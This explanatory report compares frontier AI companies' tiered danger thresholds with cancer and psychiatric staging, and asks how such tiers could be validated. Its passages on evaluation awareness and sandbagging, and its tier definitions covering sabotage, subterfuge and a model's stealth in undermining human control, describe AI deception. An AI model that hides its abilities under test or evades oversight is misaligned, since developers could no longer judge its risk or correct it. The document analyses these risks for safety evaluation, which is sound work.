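# Validating tiered warning levels for dangerous AI capabilities and misalignment

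## What are tiered warning levels, and how could one be validated?

Tiered warning levels for AI are ordered categories of danger, each with a planned response. The companies that build the most capable AI models publish such tiers in their safety policies. Before releasing a model, and sometimes while still training it, a company tests what the model can do, such as whether it can help an amateur make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. The company then decides which tier the model belongs in. A higher tier calls for stronger safeguards, tighter security or a halt to the work. Most tiers concern capability, meaning what a model can do when someone prompts it well and equips it with tools. A few concern misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims or takes actions its developers did not intend.

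Medicine has sorted patients into similar levels for much longer, and cancer stages are the best-known example. Doctors give most solid tumours a stage from I to IV, according to how far the tumour has grown, whether it has reached nearby lymph nodes and whether it has spread to distant organs. In colon cancer, a stage I tumour is still within the wall of the bowel, a stage III cancer has reached nearby lymph nodes, and a stage IV cancer has reached another organ such as the liver. Doctors use the stage to estimate how long a patient will live and to choose a treatment. Both uses could be mistaken, and researchers have spent decades working out how to check them. Validation here means that kind of checking. AI tiers need it too, because a label such as "Critical" is only useful if it tracks something about harm.

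### The four parts of a warning level

Any warning level has a definition, a set of indicators, a determination and a response. The definition is the condition a case must meet to be at that level. The indicators are the test scores, trial results or expert judgements that people use to decide whether a case meets the definition. The determination is their decision about a particular case, and the response is what people then do.

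For stage III colon cancer, the definition is that the cancer has spread to nearby lymph nodes but not to distant organs. The indicators are scans and a pathologist's examination of lymph nodes removed in surgery. Guidelines recommend examining at least twelve nodes, because checking only a few can miss the spread and put the patient in too low a stage. The determination is the stage that the care team writes in the patient's record. The response is usually chemotherapy after surgery, which stage I patients do not normally get.

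OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, went through the same steps in 2026 with a model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) places a model at the Critical level for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

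For the indicators, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write attacks for known flaws. OpenAI worried that those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so it built a second set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer when someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to go from an ordinary user's rights to full control.

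According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded in early August that it could not rule out Critical capability. On September 1 it announced that Astra met the threshold. OpenAI responded by delaying parts of the model's development and release, strengthening its safeguards and restricting access to its most advanced cyber abilities.

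The indicators don't fully match the definition, which requires success against "many" hardened critical systems. The expert results that OpenAI described concern one browser and one operating system. Generalizing from two systems to many may well be sound, but it is a judgement that another team could have made differently.

Gaps of this kind are common, because companies publish much more about their definitions and responses than about their indicators. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, criticizes the document for saying almost nothing about the evaluations, so readers have to look for them in the reports on individual models. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, writes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a threshold has been passed, and asks instead for a strong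 overall argument about safety. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, describes "early warning evaluations" but gives no cut-off scores.

Anthropic has a reasonable case for this looseness. It found that its most accurate tests changed too often to specify in advance, and that tests chosen early might miss new risks or trigger a warning too soon. The looseness also means that an outsider with only the published policy cannot repeat the rating.

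All three companies make the determination internally. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on safeguards, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee. Google refers to "the appropriate governance function" without naming it.

### The tiers now in force

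The table gives the tiers in the safety frameworks of Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026), OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) and Google (version 3.1, April 2026). In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) examined Anthropic's policy page in mid-November and found no entry dated later than its August risk report. OpenAI was still applying its 2025 definition of Critical to Astra in September 2026.

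In the table, "uplift" means how much more people can achieve with a model than without it. A "safety case" is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The security levels come from a scale by the research institute RAND, which rates defences from 1 to 5 by how capable a thief they could stop. Google added the "2+" level.

| Company and area | Lower tier | Higher tier | Planned response |
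|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make and use non-novel weapons with potential for catastrophic damage | Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse | Lower: request filters, access controls and security measures ("ASL-3 protections"). Higher: the same or stronger for more kinds of use, plus advice to policymakers |
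| Anthropic: misalignment | One threshold only: a heavily relied-on model with wide access and some capacity for independent action and subterfuge, so that sabotage raising the odds of a catastrophe is plausible | None | Regular public reports on the models' capabilities, propensities, monitoring and risk |
| Anthropic: automated research | One threshold only: could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in pace, plausibly because of automation | None | Logging and AI analysis of all critical development work, ambitious security research, alignment assessments, outside review |
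| OpenAI: biology and chemistry | High: meaningfully helps novices to create known threats | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole production cycle without people | High: strong security, and safeguards against misuse before release. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| OpenAI: cybersecurity | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of operationally relevant flaws | Critical: as described above for Astra | As for biology; High also calls for safeguards against misalignment in large-scale internal use |
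| OpenAI: self-improvement | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | High: strong security. Critical: as for biology |
| Google: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Tracked: uplift that creates a material risk of significant but not severe harm | Critical: uplift that adds expected harm at severe scale | Both: safeguards and a review of remaining risk before release. Critical: also a safety case and security level 2+ |
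| Google: cyber | None | Critical: uplift in high-impact attacks that adds expected harm at severe scale | Safeguards, safety case, security level 2+ |
| Google: harmful manipulation (exploratory) | None | Critical: can systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with severe harm | Safeguards, safety case, security level 2+ |
| Google: AI research and misalignment | Tracked: enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control | Critical: has substantially accelerated AI progress, or can automate any Google team working on AI capabilities at similar cost | Tracked: periodic assessments of misalignment risk. Critical: safety case, security level 3 or 4 |

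The companies do not agree on what makes one tier higher than another. OpenAI's tiers differ in how new the danger is. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, while a Critical capability could open unprecedented routes. Google's tiers differ in how large the harm would be, and Anthropic's two weapons tiers differ in both the weapons and who could make them. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels", and it now uses its older term "AI Safety Levels" for bundles of safeguards rather than classes of model. Its thresholds for misalignment and automated research each have only one level. No company has a graded scale comparable to the four stages used for cancer.

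The companies' frameworks also cover different risks. Anthropic has no tier for cyberattacks, and only Google has one for manipulation. OpenAI covers misalignment through a list of research topics, such as a model's ability to undermine its own safeguards, instead of a separate tier. These topics add requirements once a model reaches High or Critical in another area.

Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical level to signal that a model may soon reach that level. These thresholds differ from its Tracked levels, which represent less severe dangers in their own right. If a model reaches an alert threshold but turns out to be far from the Critical level, Google may move the threshold.

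Companies can choose to sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories set measurable risk tiers defined by capability, including at least one that the model has not reached. Where tiers do not suit a risk, they use other acceptance criteria. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it allows for several tiers. Neither text specifies where a threshold should be.

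That could change. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that Anthropic's chief executive wants governments to block new models that pass capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security. On the same day, November 30, OpenAI's leaders proposed that progress past successive thresholds should require proof of sufficient safeguards. Neither proposal is law, but under either one a tier could determine whether a company may continue building.

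### Four tests

Four questions from medicine apply to any of these tiers.

**Does the tier predict outcomes?** A cancer stage has prognostic validity to the degree that it predicts later outcomes such as death or relapse. Statisticians have formal criteria for judging this. If stage III patients lived as long as stage I patients, the distinction would be worthless for prognosis. AI tiers have prognostic validity if models in higher tiers lead to more serious harm than models in lower ones, or would without safeguards.

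**Do raters agree?** Two pathologists who look at the same slides should assign the same stage. Researchers measure this agreement, called inter-rater reliability, with statistics such as kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. An equivalent test for AI would be to give separate teams the same model and written definitions, then compare the warning levels they assign.

**Does it justify an action?** Doctors offer chemotherapy at stage III because the expected benefit outweighs the side effects. An actionable threshold is one at which acting does more good than waiting. AI safeguards also have side effects. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work to defend computer systems.

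**Can its levels be compared across revisions?** Medical committees redraw stages as tests and knowledge improve, so a patient's stage can change when the disease has not. Epidemiologists call this stage migration. A sound system lets people tell whether a level changed because the definitions were redrawn or because the underlying condition changed. AI companies often redraw their boundaries. Anthropic reworded its threshold for automated research in both April and July 2026, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

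A tier can pass one test and fail another. Two raters might agree perfectly on a label that predicts nothing, and a disease's stage might predict death very well even when no treatment exists. The tests are still related, because a rating that changes with the rater cannot predict much.

No published study appears to have tested an AI company's tiers in this way. The available evidence comes from work done for other purposes, such as capability trials, outside reviews and the companies' own accounts of their decisions, and each covers only part of the problem.

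### Where the comparison with medicine is weak

In the comparison, the model corresponds to the patient, its capabilities to the extent of the disease, the company to the doctor, the safeguards to the treatment, and serious harm to death or relapse, though some of these parallels are weak.

The comparison with cancer probably fits worst on the outcome. A cancer harms the person who has it, while a model's harm falls on other people and depends on who uses the model and how. Companies also hope never to observe severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks a danger only if nobody could have brought it about with the tools of 2021. These criteria almost guarantee that there are no past cases to learn from. Companies also apply safeguards to nearly every model they rate as dangerous before releasing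 it, so if no harm follows, the rating may have been wrong or the safeguards may have worked. A correct warning can therefore look mistaken because people acted on it, which is known as the treatment paradox.

The small number of AI models is also a problem. Cancer researchers can follow many thousands of patients for five years or more. OpenAI first placed a model, Astra, at Critical only about seven months after it first deployed one that it treated as High for cybersecurity. A model may be obsolete before anyone can follow it up. Successive models from one company also share data, methods and staff, so ten of them provide much less evidence than ten unrelated patients.

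It is sometimes unclear what a warning level applies to. Zinner describes a company filing of November 10, 2026, in which Anthropic declared its automated-research threshold met based on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that these statements can both be true, because the report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. But if a company can meet a threshold by forecast, the threshold isn't tied to a single case whose outcome anyone could check later.

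An AI company rates a model that it built and has a stake in, whereas an oncologist has no comparable interest in a patient's rating. The AI ratings also leave room for judgement. In February 2026, when Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 fell below a research threshold, it admitted that ruling the threshold out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its policy now provides for review by outsiders with no financial interest in the company. The policy requires a full review only when a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out information that readers would need to judge the risk, or when the trust that helps to oversee Anthropic asks for one.

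Finally, unlike a tumour, a model may behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this "evaluation awareness" among the limitations of its case on misalignment, along with the possibility that capabilities and propensities change suddenly as models grow. OpenAI uses the term "sandbagging" for performance in tests that differs significantly from performance in real conditions. It plans to respond either by finding ways to draw out the model's full ability or by assuming a cautious upper limit. Assuming an upper limit guards against rating a dangerous model too low, but it would also push some harmless models into higher tiers and make those tiers look less predictive than they are. The problem is harder for misalignment tiers, because the tests have to measure how a model behaves when it believes nobody is checking.

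## How does medicine test whether a stage predicts outcomes?

A cancer stage predicts outcomes for a group of patients. Researchers test the prediction by following the patients and checking whether those in higher stages did worse. "Worse" can be defined in several ways, and a staging system can pass the test under one definition but fail it under another.

Most cancer staging systems start from separate grades for the tumour (T), the lymph nodes (N) and distant spread, or metastasis (M). These grades combine in too many ways for daily use. Four grades of T and four of N give sixteen combinations, even without M. A committee therefore sorts the combinations into a few stages, and another committee might sort them differently.

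In *A comparison of published head and neck stage groupings*, Groome, Schulze and colleagues (2001) compared eight schemes for sorting patients into stages. The two bodies that maintain the TNM system had defined the stages of the official scheme without empirical investigation. Other researchers had derived the other seven schemes from patient data. Groome and colleagues applied all eight to 556 people in southern Norway who had cancer of the mouth, using deaths from that cancer as the outcome. On a scale from 0 (best) to 7 (worst), the official scheme came last with 6.50. A scheme called TANIS-3 had the best total, 1.66, although it did not come first on any single criterion, while four other schemes each came first on one.

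### Five criteria

Groome and colleagues judged staging schemes by four criteria, and a later refinement added a fifth. *Evaluating the prognostic contributions of TNM classifications and building novel staging schemes* (Qiu, Pang and colleagues, 2021) applied all five to four possible schemes for a rare cancer of the middle ear.

Most of the criteria rely on the hazard, which is the rate at which patients who are still alive at a given time die. In the Cox model, the usual tool for this work, a patient's hazard at time *t* is

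h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard all patients share, each x is a feature such as age or stage, and each b is the weight that best fits the data. Raising a feature by one unit multiplies the hazard by exp(b), the hazard ratio. A hazard ratio of 2 means one group dies at twice the rate of another.

**Hazard consistency** means that patients within a stage have similar outcomes, whichever combination of T and N put them there. To measure it, researchers compare a model that includes each patient's exact combination with one that includes only the stage. If the simpler model fits almost as well, the grouping has lost little information. The *Ninth Version of the AJCC and UICC Nasopharyngeal Cancer TNM Staging Classification* provides this kind of evidence for merging several combinations into a new stage I. Five-year survival in those subgroups ranged only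 from 94.8% to 98.4%.

**Hazard discrimination** means that patients in different stages have different outcomes. Qiu and colleagues checked whether the logarithm of the hazard ratio followed a straight line from the lowest stage to the highest. Hazard ratios of 1, 2, 4 and 8 across four stages fit a straight line because each step doubles the hazard. Ratios of 1, 2, 2.1 and 8 do not, because the hazard barely rises from stage II to stage III.

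**Explained variation** is the share of the differences in survival that the model accounts for, and it is often small. The best middle-ear scheme explained 6.97% of the variation in overall survival, and the worst 6.07%. Patients in the same stage lived for very different lengths of time, so a stage can be useful for planning care but a poor guide to what will happen to one person.

**Likelihood difference** shows whether the stage adds anything to what doctors already know. Researchers fit a statistical model using ordinary clinical facts such as age, then add the stage and see how much the likelihood increases. The likelihood is the probability that the model assigns to the outcomes that actually occurred. An AI tier could fail this test if it rose only because newer AI models are more capable, since an AI model's release date might then predict harm just as well.

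**Balance** means the stages hold similar numbers of patients. A system that puts nearly everyone in one stage does not distinguish between most patients, and survival figures for a stage with only a handful of patients are unreliable.

Qiu and colleagues rescaled the results on each criterion so that the best scheme scored 0 and the worst scored 1, then added the scores. The total only ranks the schemes against each other, so one could win even if all of them were bad. It can also make a narrow win look clearer than it is. The winning middle-ear scheme, which combined T, N and M, explained only 0.35 percentage points more of the variation than a scheme based mainly on the extent of the tumour.

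Qiu and colleagues also scored the schemes on the same 214 patients they had used to derive them, which favours schemes that fit chance features of that group. *A Proposal for HPV-Associated Oropharyngeal Carcinoma* (2025) has a stronger design. It derived new stages for a throat cancer from 2,053 patients at four institutions, then tested them on 451 patients from a separate dataset.

Statistical significance is a poor substitute for these measures. *The New American Joint Committee on Cancer/International Union Against Cancer Staging System* explains that, for stomach cancer, whether two stages differ significantly depends heavily on the size of the dataset. With enough patients, even a trivial difference in survival will be significant, while a large difference can fail to reach significance if there are too few. The second problem is more likely with frontier AI models because there are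 so few of them.

### The concordance index

Researchers often summarize discrimination with the concordance index, the share of pairs of patients in which the one with the higher stage died first. A score of 1 means the stages put every pair in the right order, and random labels would score 0.5. *Number and ratio of metastatic lymph nodes*, for example, used the index to compare ways of classifying lymph nodes in a salivary gland cancer.

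Five invented patients are enough to show the calculation.

| Patient | Stage | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ahmed | I | Still alive at 60 months, when the study ended |
| Beth | II | Died at 40 months |
| Carlos | I | Died at 30 months |
| Dana | III | Alive at 25 months, then lost contact with the study |
| Emil | III | Died at 10 months |

Five patients make ten pairs. Nobody knows whether Dana died before Ahmed, Beth or Carlos, so those three pairs are excluded and seven remain. The stages put four in the right order: Emil died before Ahmed, Beth and Carlos, and Beth died before Ahmed. One pair is in the wrong order, because Carlos died before Beth despite his lower stage. The other two pairs, Ahmed with Carlos and Dana with Emil, have the same stage, so each counts as half. The index is therefore (4 + ½ + ½) / 7, or about 0.71.

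Some versions of the index leave out pairs of patients at the same stage. For these five patients, the index is then 4/5, or 0.80. Two published figures are comparable only if both teams treated ties the same way.

The index also depends only on the order of events. If Emil had lived for 24 months instead of 10, the index would not change. It also does not measure whether doctors estimate the level of risk correctly. They could rank every patient correctly and still tell all of them that their chances were twice as good as they were.

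### When the best system depends on the criterion

Liu, Duan and colleagues (2014), in *Prognosis Evaluation in Patients with Hepatocellular Carcinoma after Hepatectomy*, compared three systems for classifying patients, using data on 774 people who had surgery for liver cancer at one Chinese hospital. TNM describes the tumour and its spread. The Barcelona Clinic Liver Cancer system (BCLC) links each stage to recommended treatments. The Hangzhou criteria, which doctors developed to choose transplant candidates, divide patients into those who meet a limit on tumour size and type and those who don't.

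| Measure | TNM | BCLC | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median survival by group, in months | 50, 22, 13, 11 | 61, 25, 11 | 50, 15 |
| Linear trend (higher is better) | **137.5** | 105.2 | 116.2 |
| Likelihood ratio (higher is better) | 150.3 | **151.1** | 148.9 |
| Concordance index (higher is better) | 0.657 | 0.682 | **0.687** |
| AIC of a combined model after removing the system (higher means a greater loss) | 5,883 | 5,912 | **5,924** |

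TNM scored highest by a clear margin on the linear trend test, which measures how steadily the hazard rises from one stage to the next. BCLC scored highest by less than 1% on the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a model fits when it includes the stages. The Hangzhou criteria had the highest concordance.

The Hangzhou criteria also did best on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), which is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of weights in the model and L is its likelihood. A lower AIC is better, and the 2k term penalizes complexity. Liu and colleagues put all three systems into one model, which had an AIC of 5,877, and then removed them one at a time. Removing the Hangzhou criteria raised the AIC the most, so they contained the most information that the other two systems lacked.

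Hangzhou and BCLC differ in concordance by only five pairs in a thousand, so their order on that measure means little. Because the Hangzhou criteria have only two groups, about half of all possible pairs are ties, which makes their score unusually sensitive to how the researchers counted ties. The difference between measures is larger for TNM, which came first on trend and last on concordance. The rankings also depended on the time horizon. BCLC was best at identifying who would die within a year, while TNM was best at three and five years.

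The most important criterion depends on how people use the stages. A researcher designing a trial wants patients within a stage to be alike. If each stage triggers a different treatment, the differences between neighbouring stages matter most, because the treatment changes from one to the next. TNM separated its top two stages poorly. Median survival was 13 months in stage III and 11 months in stage IV, and the difference was not statistically significant. AI companies tie safeguards to each tier, so discrimination between neighbouring tiers should probably matter most for them too.

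The ranking can change again with a different group of patients. Samawi, Sim and colleagues (2018), in *Prognosis of patients with hepatocellular carcinoma treated with sorafenib*, compared five staging systems on Canadians taking sorafenib for advanced liver cancer. The best was CLIP, an Italian system that combines liver function with features of the tumour. TNM came last on every measure of fit. Its 83 stage II patients had a median survival of 15.1 months, compared with 9.4 months for its 18 stage I patients, although a higher stage should mean shorter survival. BCLC put 92% of the patients in a single stage, but this poor balance reflects who takes the drug as much as how the system works. Samawi and colleagues considered the differences between the systems modest and concluded that none was optimal.

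An official update to a staging system may not improve it on every measure. According to HealthDay's *Updated guidance improves staging of HPV positive oropharyngeal cancer*, the latest stages for this throat cancer did better than the previous version on consistency, prediction and balance, but not on discrimination.

### Stages that rest on behaviour

A pathologist can count cancerous lymph nodes under a microscope. Psychiatrists have no comparable marker for most disorders, so they assign stages from what patients report, how they behave and how they manage at work or school. AI testers similarly infer what a model can do, or tends to do, largely from its behaviour.

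The most common psychiatric scheme runs from 0 to 4. People in stage 0 have a raised risk but no symptoms. Stage 1a covers mild, non-specific symptoms, and stage 1b covers "attenuated" syndromes, which are more serious but fall short of a major disorder. Stage 2 is a first full disorder, stage 3 is a persistent or recurring one, and stage 4 is severe, chronic illness.

*The progress in the field of clinical staging for mental disorders* (Clarke, Soons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 publications from 2012 to 2023 and concluded that evidence for the validity of the stages "remains scarce". Of the 58 empirical papers, 47 looked at features that accompany the stages, such as worse symptoms or weaker memory. None explicitly investigated whether using the stages helps in practice.

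Almost all the papers found that patients in later stages were more unwell. Psychiatrists use severity to assign the stages, so this pattern would appear even if the stages predicted nothing. To test prediction, researchers have to start with people who do not yet have the outcome and follow them to see who develops it.

Capon, Hickie and colleagues (2022), in *Clinical staging and the differential risks for clinical and functional outcomes*, compared 2,093 people aged 12 to 25 at clinics in Sydney by stage, both at their first assessment and over the following year. At the first assessment, less than 1% of people in stage 1a had ever been in hospital for their mental health, compared with 13% in stage 1b and 70% in stage 2 or above. For the following year, they looked only for new problems, each time leaving out anyone who already had the problem.

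| New problem within a year | Stage 1a | Stage 1b | Stage 2 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left education and work | 4.5% | 9.8% | 16.0% |
| Serious disruption of sleep patterns | 5.9% | 11.5% | 27.6% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 10.1% | 17.0% | 15.9% |
| Alcohol or drug misuse | 3.2% | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Physical illness | 5.1% | 5.8% | 6.3% |

The stages predicted some of these outcomes. People in stage 1b were about twice as likely as those in stage 1a to leave education and work or to develop suicidal thoughts. Sleep disruption was the only outcome that clearly differed between stage 1b and stage 2 or above. The stages had no detectable relationship with new substance misuse or physical illness. They therefore predicted later outcomes much less strongly than the differences at the first assessment would suggest. These results may also be biased, since 44% of people in stage 2 or above dropped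 out of follow-up, twice the rate in the lower stages.

Another approach is to count how many people at each stage move to a later one. *Applying clinical staging to young people who present for mental health care* (Hickie, Scott and colleagues, 2012) followed 209 young people for a median of 48 weeks, after independent raters had reached acceptable agreement on their stages. Of those in stage 1a, 11% moved to a later stage, compared with 19% in stage 1b and 33% in stage 2. The rate rose with each stage, but the numbers were small. Clarke and colleagues report that two people moved from stage 1a, 20 from stage 1b and 16 from stage 2.

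Levels are only comparable if researchers judge all of them against the same outcome. In *Clinical Stage Transitions in Persons Aged 12 to 25 Years*, Iorfino, Scott and colleagues followed 2,254 people for a median of 14 months. They found that 36.9% of those in stage 1a moved to stage 1b, while 12.8% of those in stage 1b moved to stage 2. The first rate is higher, but it measures how many people developed an attenuated syndrome, while the second measures how many developed a major disorder. When the researchers counted reaching stage 2 for everyone, the rates were 2.6% from stage 1a and 12.8% from stage 1b.

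Reaching the next stage is also a slightly circular outcome, because people in stage 1b already have some of the features that define stage 2 and so are closer to reaching it. An outcome outside the scale, such as losing a job, gives a cleaner test.

### Patients who move back

The counts of people progressing can also mislead when the staging rules don't allow a person's stage to improve. Martínez-Cao, de la Fuente-Tomás and colleagues (2022), in *Is it possible to stage schizophrenia?*, point out that the scheme Hickie and colleagues used does not let patients return to an earlier stage. Iorfino and colleagues likewise assigned each person the highest stage reached in their lifetime.

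When researchers allow patients to move between stages in both directions, much of the movement is to an earlier stage. Clarke and colleagues describe a French schizophrenia cohort in which 146 stage 3 patients were reassessed after a year. Of these, 42 (29%) had moved back to stage 2 and 19 had advanced to stage 4. Berendsen, Nummenin and colleagues (2021), in *Association of cognitive performance with clinical staging in schizophrenia spectrum disorders*, followed a Dutch and Belgian cohort for three years, after which 16% of patients had improved, 41% were in the same stage and 44% had declined. Bipolar disorder shows the same pattern on a smaller scale. In *A clinical staging model for bipolar disorder*, about a third of the patients in stage 4 moved back one stage within three years.

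People in the early stages of an illness can be more likely to recover than to progress. Clarke and colleagues cite a study of young people at risk of serious mental illness, 107 of whom had attenuated syndromes. Within a year, nine of these 107 had progressed to a full disorder and 34 had recovered.

Stages can still be useful despite these reversals. A patient's blood pressure also goes up and down, and it still predicts strokes. But the reversals are evidence against the idea that each stage is a step along a path, as the word "stage" suggests. A level that can fall should be dated and reassessed regularly, and its forecast should cover a stated period.

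Berendsen and colleagues also found that patients in stage 4 processed information more slowly and had poorer working memory than those in stage 2. But neither processing speed nor working memory at the start of the study predicted who would change stage over the next three or six years.

The best recent evidence that stages predict outcomes comes from outside the clinics. *Progression of Transdiagnostic Stages From Childhood to Young Adulthood* (Ratheesh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a British study that has followed children since before birth. Children who met the criteria for stage 1a at about age 12 had roughly twice the odds of reaching stage 1b in young adulthood as those who did not. This held after the researchers accounted for family adversity, temperament, early life events and other risks, so the stage improved prediction beyond those factors. The estimate is imprecise, and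 the true odds could plausibly be anywhere from 7% higher to four times as high.

### The changing risk of psychosis

The share of people in a stage who go on to develop the illness can also change while the stage's definition stays much the same. In the 1990s a clinic in Melbourne began accepting young people who seemed to be at risk of psychosis, a loss of touch with reality through hallucinations or delusions. They qualified if they had mild or very brief psychotic symptoms, or if they had a family history of psychosis and had recently been coping less well. About 40% of the people in an early sample developed psychosis within a year. Rates in later samples were mostly lower, and pooled estimates of the one-year rate across many clinics fell from about 22% in 2012 to about 15% in 2021.

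Changes in referral explain part of the fall. Early patients often arrived through other mental health services, which had already filtered out many milder cases. As the clinics became better known, more young people came on their own or through schools and families, often sooner after their symptoms began. The clinics' treatments may also have prevented some cases.

An invented example shows how strongly referral can affect the results. Suppose the criteria correctly label 80% of the people who will develop psychosis and mistakenly label 40% of those who will not. A clinic assesses 100 people, of whom 30 will develop psychosis. The criteria label 24 of these 30 and 28 of the other 70, so 24 of the 52 labeled people, or 46%, develop psychosis. The clinic then advertises widely, and only 10 of its next 100 visitors will develop psychosis. Now the criteria label 8 of the 10 and 36 of the other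 90, so the rate falls to 8 in 44, or 18%, even though the criteria still label 80% of the people who will develop psychosis and 40% of those who will not.

AI tiers have a similar weakness, since a rate of harm observed among vetted customers would not carry over to a public release.

Even a high rate among people with the label doesn't show how many cases the label misses. In the invented example, the criteria miss a fifth of cases, and no criteria can identify people who never visit a clinic. The label can also correctly predict later problems but be wrong about which ones. According to *Advances in clinical staging, early intervention, and the prevention of psychosis*, many people with the label never develop psychosis but still have other symptoms or get worse.

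Some researchers have responded by widening both the criteria and the outcome. Clarke and colleagues describe a study of 114 young people that covered the risk of severe depression, mania and borderline personality disorder as well as psychosis. After a year, 34% of those who met the broader criteria had developed a full disorder, compared with 3% of those who did not. The difference is large, but the outcome was serious mental illness in general, so these figures cannot be compared with the older ones for psychosis.

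### The treatment paradox

The treatment paradox can completely hide a good forecast. Suppose that without treatment, 40% of patients in a high stage and 10% of those in a low stage would die within five years. If doctors treat only the high-stage patients, and the treatment cuts their risk of death by three quarters, then 10% of each group will die and the stage will seem not to predict death.

| Per 1,000 patients | Low stage | High stage |
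|---|---|---|
| Deaths if nobody has treatment | 100 | 400 |
| Deaths that treatment prevents | 0 | 300 |
| Deaths that researchers observe | 100 | 100 |

The two stages now look the same. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the stage predicts nothing, even though it correctly identified the patients in greater danger. If doctors then abandoned the stage and stopped the treatment, 300 more people in every 1,000 at the high stage would die.

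If the untreated risks are H in the high stage and L in the low stage, the observed difference disappears when treatment cuts the high-stage risk by a fraction 1 − L/H. With risks of 40% and 10%, that fraction is 1 − 10/40, or three quarters. A weaker treatment would leave part of the difference visible. A treatment that cut the high-stage risk by 90% would lower it to 4%, and the high stage would appear safer than the low one.

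Researchers have a few ways around this. They can use records from before the treatment existed, although other aspects of care will have changed since then. If there is real doubt about whether the treatment works, they can run a trial that assigns it at random within each stage. They can also compare untreated patients across the stages, but this is only fair if those patients are typical of their stage. They seldom are, because doctors tend to have reasons for choosing whom to treat.

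In some studies, every patient gets the same treatment. Samawi and colleagues studied only patients who took the same drug, so differences in drug treatment between stages could not hide differences in risk, but the results apply only to patients on that drug.

Where treatment varies, researchers can include it in the statistical model, as the committee that revised the stages for nasopharyngeal cancer did. The boundaries between its three stages lay at hazard ratios of 2.5 and 5 before it accounted for chemotherapy, and at 3.5 and 7.5 afterwards. The order of the stages stayed the same but the gaps widened, as one would expect if chemotherapy had made the higher stages look less dangerous than they would be without it.

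The psychiatric results are harder to interpret because everyone in the study by Capon and colleagues received care suited to their case. The use of psychiatric medication rose from 17% in stage 1a to 55% in stage 1b and 90% in stage 2 or above. The higher stages may have predicted few new problems because they are poor predictors, or because treatment prevented some of those problems. Without comparable untreated people, we can't tell which explanation is right.

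## Do biological and cyber capability tiers predict harm?

A capability tier predicts harm only if the model's test scores reflect what it can do in practice and that ability gives people real uplift. Someone must then attempt something harmful with the model, or the model must do so on its own, and the attempt must succeed. If any of these conditions fails, a model in a high tier may be no more dangerous than one in a low tier.

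Developers and outside testers have scored models in great detail, but estimates of uplift come from a few trials, most of them small. Records of attempted harm are patchy, and no AI model has caused a catastrophe of the kind the tiers describe.

### Novices in a laboratory

The lower biological tiers concern people with little training, so the most direct test is to give such people a model and see what they can do in a real laboratory. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) reported the largest public trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. In the summer of 2025, they recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked.

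The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in up to 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial does not cause disease. They received goals but no instructions. The models ran without their usual safety filters, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks.

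| Measure | With AI models | Internet only | Ratio | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 | 95% interval 0.24 to 2.62 |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 | P = 0.059 |
| Same task, counting only people with near-full attendance | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 | P = 0.025 |
| Estimate for a typical task, pooling all five | | | 1.42 | 95% interval 0.74 to 2.62 |

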